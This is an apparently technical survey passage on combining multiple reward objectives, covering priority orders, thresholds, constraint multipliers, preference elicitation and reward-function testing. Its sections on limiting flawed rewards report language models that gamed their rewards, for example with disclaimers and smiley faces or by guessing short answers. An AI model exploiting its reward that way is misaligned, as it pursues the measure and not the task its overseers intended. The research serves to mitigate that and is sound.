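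Favouring balance between objectives also needs a separate argument, because someone can dislike losses on every objective and still accept a loss on one for a large enough gain on another. Fairness is a reason for balance when the objectives belong to different people, since a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another, but not when both objectives belong to the same owner. Von Winterfeldt's finding that people prefer balanced amounts of gasoline and beef is more relevant to that case, though it covers only two goods.

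SFELLA also doesn't reproduce loss aversion for small amounts. Its slope is the same just above and just below zero, so a loss of 0.01 counts only about 1% more than a gain of 0.01, while a loss of 3 counts about 14 times as much as a gain of 3. If people's dislike of losses already shaped the care reward, for example because they were asked how bad a collision would be, the function counts that dislike twice.

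Loss aversion can therefore help in choosing which functions to try, and it may help predict which compromises people will accept. It does not establish whether a particular owner wants the robot to weigh losses this way. Smith and colleagues say that their results do not comprehensively show that these functions model human preferences safely.

### Limiting the damage from a flawed reward

A second reason to use these functions is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Smith and colleagues suppose, but did not test, that an agent will put less pressure on any one measure if no objective can dominate the others.

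An upper limit on utility protects against an inflated score much better than diminishing returns alone. Suppose a bug lets the robot raise its task score from 10 to 1,000 without delivering more parcels. A sum rises by 990, so the robot would sacrifice almost any amount of care. SFELLA rises by only 4.5, but the robot would still let care fall from 5 to about −1.3. ELA, which has an upper limit, rises by less than 0.0001, so the robot would give up almost no care.

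The protection fails if the flawed reward is the lowest one. If covering the sensor is the easiest way to raise a poor care score, maximin makes that the robot's best action.

Several later experiments with language models bear on the idea. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on one learned reward. With the raw reward, its answers beat the starting model's in only 0.1% of comparisons, after a correction for length. Passing the reward through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 raised this to 70.8%. Cutting off extreme rewards gave 0%, so an upper limit alone was not enough. The benefit of the curve was smaller with a training method that doesn't use a second network to predict rewards, which suggests that part of it came from more stable training. Because the experiment used only one reward, it can't show whether balancing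 several rewards helps.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a language model with two rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They applied a logarithm to harmlessness scores above a threshold and doubled the penalty below it. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the new model to one trained on a plain sum of the rewards in 75% of non-tied comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The plain-sum model had learned to collect reward with disclaimers and smiley faces. Removing the logarithm changed the results only modestly, but removing the extra penalty reduced the helpfulness figure to 7%.

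An earlier paper, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), also found that summing transformed rewards gave more balanced scores than summing raw ones. The advantage was largest when training moved the model far from its starting point, which was also when it exploited the rewards most.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly shifted weight towards rewards that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems was 37.5% with fixed equal weights and 60.7% with shifting weights. Its format and length scores fell from about 94 to about 70, so the average of the three scores went down while the lowest went up. A maximin utility function, which ranks results by their lowest score, would favour the shifting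 weights here.

Stricter rules have had less consistent results. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model to give medical advice, using a checklist to score its answers. When the reward added up the checklist items, a separate score based on doctors' criteria fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0. When the reward gave credit only for fully satisfied groups of items, and included conditions that could void a group, that separate score fell only to 36.8.

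Other evidence also suggests that these functions have limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models long balancing tasks and showed them rewards with diminishing returns or a target level. The models often began well but sometimes went on to pursue one objective without limit. Seeing a suitable reward was therefore not enough to keep them balanced, though the experiment didn't test models trained on one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaping rewards can't withstand very aggressive optimisation, and recommends also limiting how much training changes the model.

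*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for caution. In its model, an agent chooses between an action that always earns an easy reward and one that pursues a harder reward but sometimes fails. The paper proves that if the utility function treats the two rewards alike and scores one success above none, the average course of training leads to the easy action, wherever training starts. The result applies to SFELLA, MORE and the Gini weights used above when success is scored as 1 and failure as 0.

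The theorem does not apply to maximin because maximin gives no credit for a single success, but maximin did badly in three of Li and colleagues' four mathematics tests. In one test, they rewarded a model for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). Maximin gave a long correct solution the same score as a wrong one, so the model learned to guess in about nine tokens. It solved 21.9% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 63.4% when trained on correctness alone. When they instead gave full credit for short correct answers, half credit for long correct ones and none for wrong ones, the model solved 58.1% and its answers were 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

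## Priority orders, thresholds and constraints

Most functions that favour balance still let a large gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. Some robot owners reject this trade-off because they think no number of deliveries justifies knocking someone down. Their designer could put care first and use deliveries only to choose between equally careful policies, count deliveries only once the robot reaches a good enough level of care, or maximise deliveries subject to a limit on average harm. These three rules can sound alike in a written specification, but they select different policies.

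### Strict priority

A strict lexicographic order ranks policies the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The procedure is:

1. Find the highest available score on the most important objective and discard every policy below it.
2. Among the remaining policies, find the highest score on the next objective and discard every policy below that.
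3. Continue until one policy remains or the objectives run out.

If care comes first, the delivery robot always chooses Careful, worth (1, 10). It would reject a new policy worth (9, 9.9), even though that policy delivers nine times as much with 1% less care.

The second step matters only when policies tie on the first objective, and measured scores almost never tie exactly, so the lower objectives stop affecting the choice. An engineer can recognise this fault when changing or even deleting the task reward leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. Noise adds to the problem, because if two equally careful policies have estimated care scores of 5.001 and 4.999, the choice between them depends on estimation error.

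*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adds a tolerance τ for near-ties. The agent estimates each action's future reward separately for each objective. In every state, it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the first objective, then keeps those within τ of the best remaining action on the second, and so on. It then picks at random from those left. Suppose the delivery robot's designer puts care first, allows a tolerance on care alone, and picks the policy with the highest task score among those within the tolerance. A tolerance below 5 selects Careful, one from 5 up to 9 selects Middle, and one of 9 or more selects Fast.

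Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically best policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the smallest gap between two action values. Nobody knows that gap in advance. For a larger τ, they show that the loss on each of the first two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ), because the agent can give up a little at every step. With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10, which equals the total care that Careful earns.

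Their second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while a penalty keeps the first from falling noticeably below the level it had reached. In randomly generated problems, both families' learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards.

The researchers also gave their agents a safety cost as the first objective and a task reward as the second. They compared them with three constrained algorithms, which limited the average cost, set bounds on both cost and reward, or limited the probability of a high cost. Each algorithm ran ten times in each of three environments:

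- In a pole-balancing task, the value-based lexicographic agent earned the most reward of the safer agents, roughly matching agents that ignored safety.
- In a grid with unsafe squares, where chance moved the agent 10% of the time, the same agent was the safest but earned no reward. The two policy-based agents earned the most reward, and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms.
- At a busy road intersection, every agent had about as many collisions as one acting at random, but still learned to reach its destination more often.

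A strict priority would produce the grid result if every trip carried some risk. Skalse and colleagues describe the agents in the intersection result as failing gracefully, since they still improved on the second objective. For a real car this would be a poor way to fail, and a designer would want training to stop when the first objective doesn't improve.

### Good enough, then the next objective

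Thresholded lexicographic order replaces "as careful as possible" with "careful enough". To apply "care must be at least 4, then maximise task", the designer:

1. Caps every care score at 4, so Fast keeps its 1 while Middle and Careful both get 4.
2. Keeps the policies with the highest capped score, which are Middle and Careful.
3. Chooses the one with the higher task score, which is Middle, at (5, 5).

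The cap is meant to create ties, which the task reward then breaks. If no policy reaches the threshold, the rule selects the one that comes closest. With a threshold of 12, that would be Careful.

The choice can jump when the threshold moves slightly. Raising it from 5 to 5.1 switches the robot from Middle to Careful and costs four deliveries. The threshold also has units, and an engineer who rescales the care reward without rescaling the threshold changes the rule. The experiments by Smith and colleagues show how much this matters. After training, the agents had these performance scores:

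| Environment | Thresholded agent | Thresholded agent, care reward × 0.1 | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 36.00 | 27.58 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 43.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Box pushing | 40.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 43.63 | 43.70 | 43.70 |

With the original units, the thresholded agent did far better than the plain sum in three environments. When the care reward was divided by 10, the advantage disappeared, probably because the smaller penalties no longer crossed the threshold. Multiplying the care reward by 100 also lowered the agent's average performance during learning in the bottle environments, from 1.81 to −0.48 in one and from 27.09 to 14.60 in the other.

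A hard threshold can also make an agent stop acting. Suppose the robot reaches a crowded corridor where any movement has a 2% chance of a collision, but the threshold allows at most 1%. Only waiting meets the threshold, so the robot waits, however many parcels it is carrying. In the training records, the care score is high, the task score stays flat, and runs last until the time limit.

The thresholded agent stalled this way with breakable bottles. In some repetitions, its task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000, as the agent explored less and reached risky states less often. A designer can have the robot call a person when no action meets the thresholds, or use a smooth function such as soft maximin.

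### Low-impact agents

These environments came from research on low-impact agents, which pursue a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. Researchers hope that one general penalty for disturbance will cover damage the designer forgot to list. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) treats impact as a separate objective and tests several selection rules based on lexicographic order.

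Their impact reward is the change in a potential, a number calculated from the state of the environment. In the doors environment, the potential is 0 when all doors are closed and −1 when any door is open. Opening a door therefore costs one point, and closing it returns the point. Without discounting, the total over a run is

impact return = Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The penalty covers only damage that remains at the end. The current state also shows how much impact the agent has caused so far, so the agent needs no separate record of past impact rewards.

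The researchers compared these agents with an ordinary agent trained only on the task reward, and judged both by a performance score hidden from them. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, the thresholded rules could find policies that balanced task and impact, but the agents sometimes stalled when the risk was too high. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also found that non-linear selection rules interact badly with noisy value estimates. A small error has little effect on a weighted sum, but it can move an action's estimated value across a threshold and change which action the agent chooses.

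How well the penalty works depends on how impact is defined. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert list several proposed definitions, including departures from the default course of events and irreversible changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that such penalties can give an agent a reason to prevent irreversible changes, whoever makes them. A delivery robot with that penalty might stop a decorator from painting a wall. Krakovna and colleagues trace these incentives to the choice of baseline state with which the agent compares the world and the way it measures deviation from that state.

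### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning maximises one expected return while keeping other expected returns within limits. The robot would maximise E[task] subject to E[care] ≥ 4. If it must use the same policy every day, the best choice is again Middle.

If the robot may choose at random, Middle is no longer best. Choosing Fast on two days out of three and Careful on the third gives an average of (7, 4), which meets the care floor of 4 exactly and has a higher task return than Middle. But the robot falls below the floor on the Fast days, which bring in 20 of every 21 points of task return. As with the choice between SER and ESR, the owner may have meant to allow this if care measures wear on the furniture, but probably not if it measures injuries.

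The usual solution method gives each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty rate that the algorithm adjusts during training. With one multiplier λ, the robot maximises

task + λ × (care − 4)

Training then repeats four steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on this combined score.
2. Measure the policy's average care.
3. Raise λ if care is below 4, and lower it if care is above 4, but never below zero.
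4. Return to the first step with the new λ.

The multiplier is a weight that the algorithm finds for itself, so the method inherits the blind spot of weighted sums. At λ = 1, Fast and Careful both score 7 and Middle scores 6. Below 1 Fast wins, and above 1 Careful wins. Suppose λ starts at 0 and each update changes it by a tenth of the gap between care and 4:

| Round | λ | Fast | Middle | Careful | Choice |
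|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | Fast |
| 2 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 5.3 | 2.8 | Fast |
| 3 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Fast |
| 4 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 | Fast |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 8.2 | Careful |
| 6 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 4.6 | Fast |
| 7 | 0.9 | 7.3 | 5.9 | 6.4 | Fast |
| 8 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 8.2 | Careful |

From round 3 on, the robot repeats Fast, Fast, Careful. The average over a cycle is exactly (7, 4), but the owner receives whichever policy the robot had when training stopped. If the limit is impossible to meet, such as an average care of 12, the multiplier λ keeps rising instead. An engineer should therefore plot λ as well as the scores.

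A designer who wants every run to meet the floor can instead limit the share of runs whose care falls below 4, counting each such run as 1 and every other run as 0. Fast then scores 10 − λ, while Middle stays at 5 and Careful at 1, so Middle scores highest for any multiplier above 5. If the owner tolerates violations in 1% of runs, the best mixture uses Fast on one day in a hundred and Middle on the rest, for an average task return of 5.05.

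### Damping the oscillation

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) explains why multipliers oscillate. In the simplest case, one player changes x to raise the product xy while the other changes y to lower it. If both take steps of size α, every update multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), which is always above 1, so they spiral outwards. For suitable problems, the average of all the policies from training still converges, but developers normally release the last one.

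Their remedy is to anticipate the next change. If g is the current slope for the multiplier and g′ the previous one, the update uses 2g − g′, so a constraint violation that is already shrinking raises the multiplier less. They prove that the last policy then converges to the best one in an idealised setting, provided that some policy meets every constraint by some margin. For neural networks, they prove only that it ends up near the best policy.

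They tested the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using deliberately large steps that destabilise the standard method. Their version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, though the scores came from the same learned models that guided training. The test shows that the correction helps when training is unstable, but it is weaker evidence about carefully tuned runs. The correction would not make the delivery robot choose Middle either, because with a stable multiplier the robot would settle close to the mixture of Fast and Careful.

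### Constraints in language-model training

Language-model researchers took up these methods in 2023. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict people's preferences between a model's answers. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned a helpfulness reward, and another learned a cost, trained to be positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones.

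The researchers first required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they constrained the average cost instead and added an adjustable safety margin. Without the margin, nine answers with a cost of −1 would offset one with a cost of 8. After three rounds of training on the Alpaca-7B model, with new attack prompts from the second round on, human evaluators judged it more helpful and less harmful. An adaptive multiplier also balanced the two goals better than a fixed weighting.

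*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) used constraints to stop a model from exploiting its rewards. A reward model is useful only up to some score, beyond which higher scores can accompany worse answers. To find that point, a researcher can train a model to maximise the reward without restraint and compare its scores with a more trusted evaluation, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes. The constraint then keeps the reward within its useful range. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlations between reward models shift these points, so a designer can't safely set each model's limit separately.

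Much later work tries to strengthen Safe RLHF's average constraint. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and aims for a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates each answer. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats the average-cost version as the standard one.

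Some limits work well as averages. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises a model's task reward subject to a limit on the average number of tokens per answer. Long answers to hard problems can use the tokens saved by short answers to easy ones, and nobody is worse off if a single answer exceeds the limit.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) limit how often violations occur. They start from a common training method that samples several answers to one prompt and divides their scores by the spread within the group. If the designer combines reward and costs before this division, changing one multiplier changes the spread, which changes the influence of every other term. The researchers therefore normalise each term separately and apply the multipliers afterwards.

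They trained a driving model with 3 billion parameters and asked for at least 99% compliance on avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. These are the results on difficult real scenes:

| Training | Overall score | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
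| Reward falls to zero after any violation | 0.612 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Learned multipliers gave the best overall score, though with somewhat less progress along the route. The all-or-nothing reward did worse than no reinforcement learning, and Girgis and colleagues suggest that it gave the model too little to learn from once any rule was broken. The constrained model still missed the 99% target for avoiding collisions and staying in the drivable area, and in synthetic test scenes it avoided at-fault collisions only 85.3% of the time. An older constrained algorithm, which trains a second network to predict rewards, scored 0.737 on the real scenes and slightly outscored the new method on the synthetic ones, so most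 of the gain seems to come from using constraints at all.

In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for short solutions to school mathematics problems and made correctness a constraint. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 88.7% of the problems, using an average of 257 tokens. A recent method without such constraints produced answers half as long but solved only 76.8%.

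Adaptive multipliers can also help without training the model. *CAPO* (2026) searches for standing instructions for a language-model agent and ranks each candidate by its task score minus a penalty for every constraint it violates. Searches with fixed weights didn't keep the agent within its limits across all the domains tested. When the multipliers rose and fell with the measured violations, the search moved towards instructions that kept the agent within those limits.

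## Finding the function that matches people's preferences

A utility function can do well in simulated tests and still rank policies differently from the people affected by the results. The delivery robot's owner may know that care matters without knowing whether their preferences are best described by a weighted sum, maximin or a threshold. The designer has to find out by asking the owner, before, during or after training.

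### When to ask

If the owner can state the utility function before training, the agent has to learn only one policy, which takes the least computation. Hayes and colleagues recommend this approach when the function is known and unlikely to change. If the function turns out to be wrong, the designer has to train the agent again.

The designer can also ask about preferences during training. The agent shows the user what several candidate policies would achieve, the user ranks them, and the agent updates its estimate of the utility function along with its policy. Hayes and colleagues suggest this for a travel planner whose user can state a budget but can't put a number on comfort. Training can then concentrate on policies the user might want, but the user has to keep answering questions while the agent learns.

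If preferences are unknown or likely to change, the agent can learn a set of policies and let a person choose one afterwards. The set has to contain a best policy for every utility function the person might have. If the robot owner's utility function is known to be a weighted sum, Fast and Careful are enough. If it could be any function that rises with each score, the set also needs Middle, unless the owner cares only about average scores and lets the robot choose between Fast and Careful at random.

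This arrangement suits a reservoir with many stakeholders. It also suits a robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and save it when energy is scarce, an example from *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Looking at real options can also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that treats pollution as a single score. Someone maps the results and notices high levels around a school, so the designer can give sensitive areas their own objective.

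The drawback is the amount of training. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rejects retraining a policy for each choice of weights as too inefficient when the choices have to be closely spaced. A common alternative is to train one network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them without retraining.

The designer still has to decide which weights to train on. *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Agapitos and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible weights into regions and trains one such network for each. After every stage of training, a statistical model predicts how much each objective would improve with further training on each set of weights. The algorithm then picks the weights with the best forecast, after adding a bonus for uncertainty. It outperformed several earlier methods on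 simulated robots. The search aims for the largest hypervolume and doesn't use anyone's stated preferences, so someone still has to choose among the policies it finds. It also uses only weighted sums, so it would not look for a policy like Middle.

*Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns* (Malerba and Mannion, 2021) extended the idea to non-linear functions. The agent collected coloured items in a small grid and received a randomly drawn utility function at the start of each run, such as one that gives no credit for a colour until the agent has collected enough of it. A user could therefore supply the function after training, if it belongs to a family the agent trained on. The experiment used only functions drawn by a computer, so it did not test whether real users could express their preferences this way.

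A person can also correct the choice while the agent is working. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that learns a set of policies and watches the user's reaction after each action. If the user seems displeased, it apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to a policy that fits them better.

### Asking about trade-offs and gambles

The most direct question to ask a person is how much of one objective they would give up for another. For example, the robot's owner could say how many deliveries they would trade for one more point of care, starting from (5, 5) and then from (10, 1). An owner whose utility is a weighted sum would give the same answer both times, while one whose utility is the Nash product would give up 0.83 deliveries from (5, 5) and 5 from (10, 1).

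Gambles reveal more. Suppose the designer assigns a utility of 0 to a day worth (1, 1) and 1 to a day worth (10, 10). The owner then chooses between a certain day of Middle and a gamble that gives the perfect day with probability p and the bad day otherwise. At the p where the owner is indifferent,

u(5, 5) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so the answer is the utility of Middle. A weighted sum always gives 4/9, or about 0.44, whatever the weights. An owner who names 0.7 therefore doesn't have one.

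Such questions require a precision that people may not have. Von Winterfeldt's participants, for example, gave statements of indifference that were not fully reliable. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) argue that numerical ratings are unnatural and vary with mood, while comparisons between two options are easier and more stable.

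### Fitting a function to comparisons

If people only say which of two options they prefer, the designer needs a model that connects their choices to a utility function. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Two equally good options each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and the better option's chance approaches 100% as the gap in utility grows. A program then searches for the function that makes the recorded answers most likely.

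Zintgraf and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead, a statistical model that keeps an estimate and a margin of uncertainty for every possible score vector. It can fit curved functions and works with few answers. The procedure is:

1. Show the user the value vectors of two available policies and ask which is better.
2. Update the estimated utility function.
3. Pick the policy with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far, and ask about it.
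4. Repeat until the user is satisfied.

The researchers compared several kinds of question. In pairwise comparison, the user compares each new policy only with the current favourite. In ranking, the user places each new policy in an ordered list of all the policies seen so far. In clustering, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups.

Their main tests used simulated users, whose utility functions the researchers had written. With five objectives and 100 repetitions, ranking and clustering found better policies than pairwise comparison, especially when the simulated answers were noisy. Assuming an equally weighted sum at the start also helped, but only if the program dropped that assumption after about five questions. Keeping it eventually led to worse results than making no assumption.

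The researchers then collected 50 responses from online workers, who compared job offers by salary, days at home and length of probation. The workers answered as an imaginary person described to them in writing, which let the researchers calculate the utility of each choice. In one minute, people answered about 15 pairwise questions or eight to ten of the other kinds, and all three methods reached similar utility. Ranking lost the advantage it had in the simulations, although most people liked it best.

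Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam used the system with their own preferences. Software had simulated 256 settings for a busy area and scored them on 11 objectives, and the researchers removed the dominated ones, leaving 75. One expert looked at 20 settings when comparing pairs and 12 when ranking, and the other looked at 22 and 8. They ended up with the same setting when they ranked, but with different settings when they compared pairs. Nobody knew their true utilities, so the trial can't show how accurate either method was.

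### Searching for weights with a person

A designer who has settled on a weighted sum can adjust the weights until the formula agrees with a person's choices. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this agreement, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, which are complete records of what the agent did in a run, and the formula ranks the same ones. The coefficient is

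(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

where P is the number of pairs that both rank the same way, Q the number they rank in opposite ways, X the number tied only by the formula and Y the number tied only by the person. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If the robot's owner ranks Middle first, Fast second and Careful last, a plain sum of the scores gets −0.82 and maximin gets 0.82. Maximin misses a perfect score because it ties Fast and Careful.

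*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people tune weights. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander to match the preferences of one of the researchers, who acted as the domain expert. All eleven could see how their weights scored both landings in each of 15 pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's weights touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and results varied widely within them.

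Tuning was slow even for people who saw the coefficient. They changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore also had a program adjust the reward to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. In three simulated tasks, this worked at least as well as fitting a Bradley–Terry model in the usual way.

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each comparison comes with a stated set of weights. For example, a person might judge two runs as if care counted for 70%. The method learns a vector of rewards and a policy that accepts any weights. Because the weights are given, it doesn't learn which weights the person holds.

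### When no weights can fit

No weights make Middle the robot's best policy. The designer can therefore ask the owner whether they prefer Middle to Fast and whether they prefer Middle to Careful. If the owner answers yes to both, no weighted sum describes their preferences, and the designer should stop searching for weights.

A fitting program may hide this result. Suppose it fits a weighted sum to an owner who always picks Middle. With positive weights, the model predicts the wrong answer to at least one of the two questions. If the program rules out negative weights, the best fit sets both weights to zero, so the model predicts that the owner chooses at random, even though the owner is perfectly consistent. If the program allows negative weights, both weights become negative, as if the owner disliked both deliveries and care.

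One surprising answer could be a mistake, so the designer should repeat the test with other policies. The test rules out weighted sums of the raw scores, but not sums of curved functions of each score, such as logarithms, which can rank Middle first. An owner who prefers Fast to Middle may still have a non-linear function.

### What comparisons leave open

Several functions can fit all of the owner's answers, so the most useful questions are those for which the remaining functions predict different answers. If the owner has only said that Middle beats Fast and Careful, the designer can't tell whether the function is maximin or the Nash product. Asking whether Brisk, worth (9, 4), beats Middle would distinguish the two.

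Inferring the separate objectives from a person's overall choices is even harder. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. In its setup, a person comparing two options can answer that the first is better, the second is better, both are equally good, or the two are incomparable. Common methods discard the last answer, even though it shows the designer that the objectives conflict.

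In their model, the person has a hidden utility for each objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantage on each. The four answers have these scores:

- First is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂| / √2 + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. The constants α and β describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive they are to conflict.

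Assuming that utilities are weighted sums of known features, Drago and colleagues proved that enough varied comparisons determine the sum of the hidden utilities, apart from a constant, but not the individual utilities. With two objectives, the comparisons don't show which is which or how far apart the utilities are. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives fit the comparisons equally well.

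The missing information can change the choice of policy. Suppose the owner's true utilities match the robot's scores, so Fast is worth (10, 1). Dividing the gap between each policy's two numbers by ten, while keeping their sum, changes Fast to (5.95, 5.05) and Careful to (5.05, 5.95), and leaves Middle at (5, 5). If γ is also ten times larger, the probabilities of all four answers stay the same. But maximin picks Middle with the original numbers and ranks it last with the new ones. A designer who plans to use maximin therefore can't rely on overall comparisons alone and needs separate evidence about each objective, such as the separately written rewards.

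Fitting is also harder when people may answer "incomparable". Drago and colleagues showed that no model with sensible behaviour in extreme cases makes the error a convex function of the differences in utility. A standard program can therefore stop at a solution that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists.

### Averages and single outcomes need different questions

The wording of a question determines whether the answer fits SER, which applies the function to averages, or ESR, which applies it to each run. An owner asked only about yearly averages may prefer (5.5, 5.5) to (5, 5). The same owner may still reject the daily coin toss between Fast and Careful that produces the higher average. Both answers are reasonable, but the first question leaves out how the days differ.

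The two criteria also require different amounts of information. Under SER, the designer needs to know only how the owner ranks averages, because any function that preserves that ranking selects the same policy. The Amsterdam experts gave this kind of information, because each setting's scores were averaged over ten simulations.

Under ESR, a ranking of single outcomes isn't enough to identify the utility function. Maximin and its square root rank all certain outcomes in the same order, but they differ on whether an even chance of (10, 10) or (1, 1) is better than Middle. Maximin gives the gamble an expected utility of 5.5 and Middle 5, while the square root gives the gamble 2.08 and Middle 2.24. Only a question that includes a gamble can distinguish the two functions. A designer can describe the gamble concretely, for example as ten working days of which five go perfectly and five go badly.

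### Testing a finished function

Before training an agent, the designer can write down a few concrete runs, rank them by hand and check whether the reward function ranks them the same way. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked, presuming that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine functions they could evaluate gave the car that crashed a higher score.

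The researchers then used gambles to check all nine reward functions, including the other two. For each function, they calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked scored higher than driving it. Even under the strictest function, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

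A simple case shows how this happens. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The crash penalty looks large, and the function correctly ranks the three outcomes. But if p is the chance of success, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. The function therefore favours driving as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the designer would have to set the penalty at about a million.

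With such a penalty, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good driving policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The function that defines good driving should stay the same throughout.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores a function against the hand ranking, but a function can score high despite a serious error. In the driving example, people would probably rank staying parked above a 10% chance of a crash, while the function does the opposite. The other five pairs match, so the coefficient is 0.67. But the one mismatch is about whether a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips should drive at all, so the designer should check the mismatches as well as the score.

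In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, the coefficient helped 11 practitioners choose the better of two finished reward functions in a small grid world. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's performance measure rather than a person, so it was probably more consistent than a real expert's would be. In this environment, 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same results as 1,200.

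The robot's owner should rank some runs from video and others from their scores alone. If the function matches the rankings made from scores but not those made from video, the separate rewards probably leave out something the owner can see, such as a near miss, and changing the utility function won't fix this omission. The designer should also keep these runs out of the data used to fit the function, since a function can match the answers it was fitted to and fail on new ones.

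### When people disagree

The robot may serve several people whose utility functions differ. *LEMUR* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward to each teacher's comparisons, which keeps their disagreements visible. Someone then has to decide how to combine the rewards.

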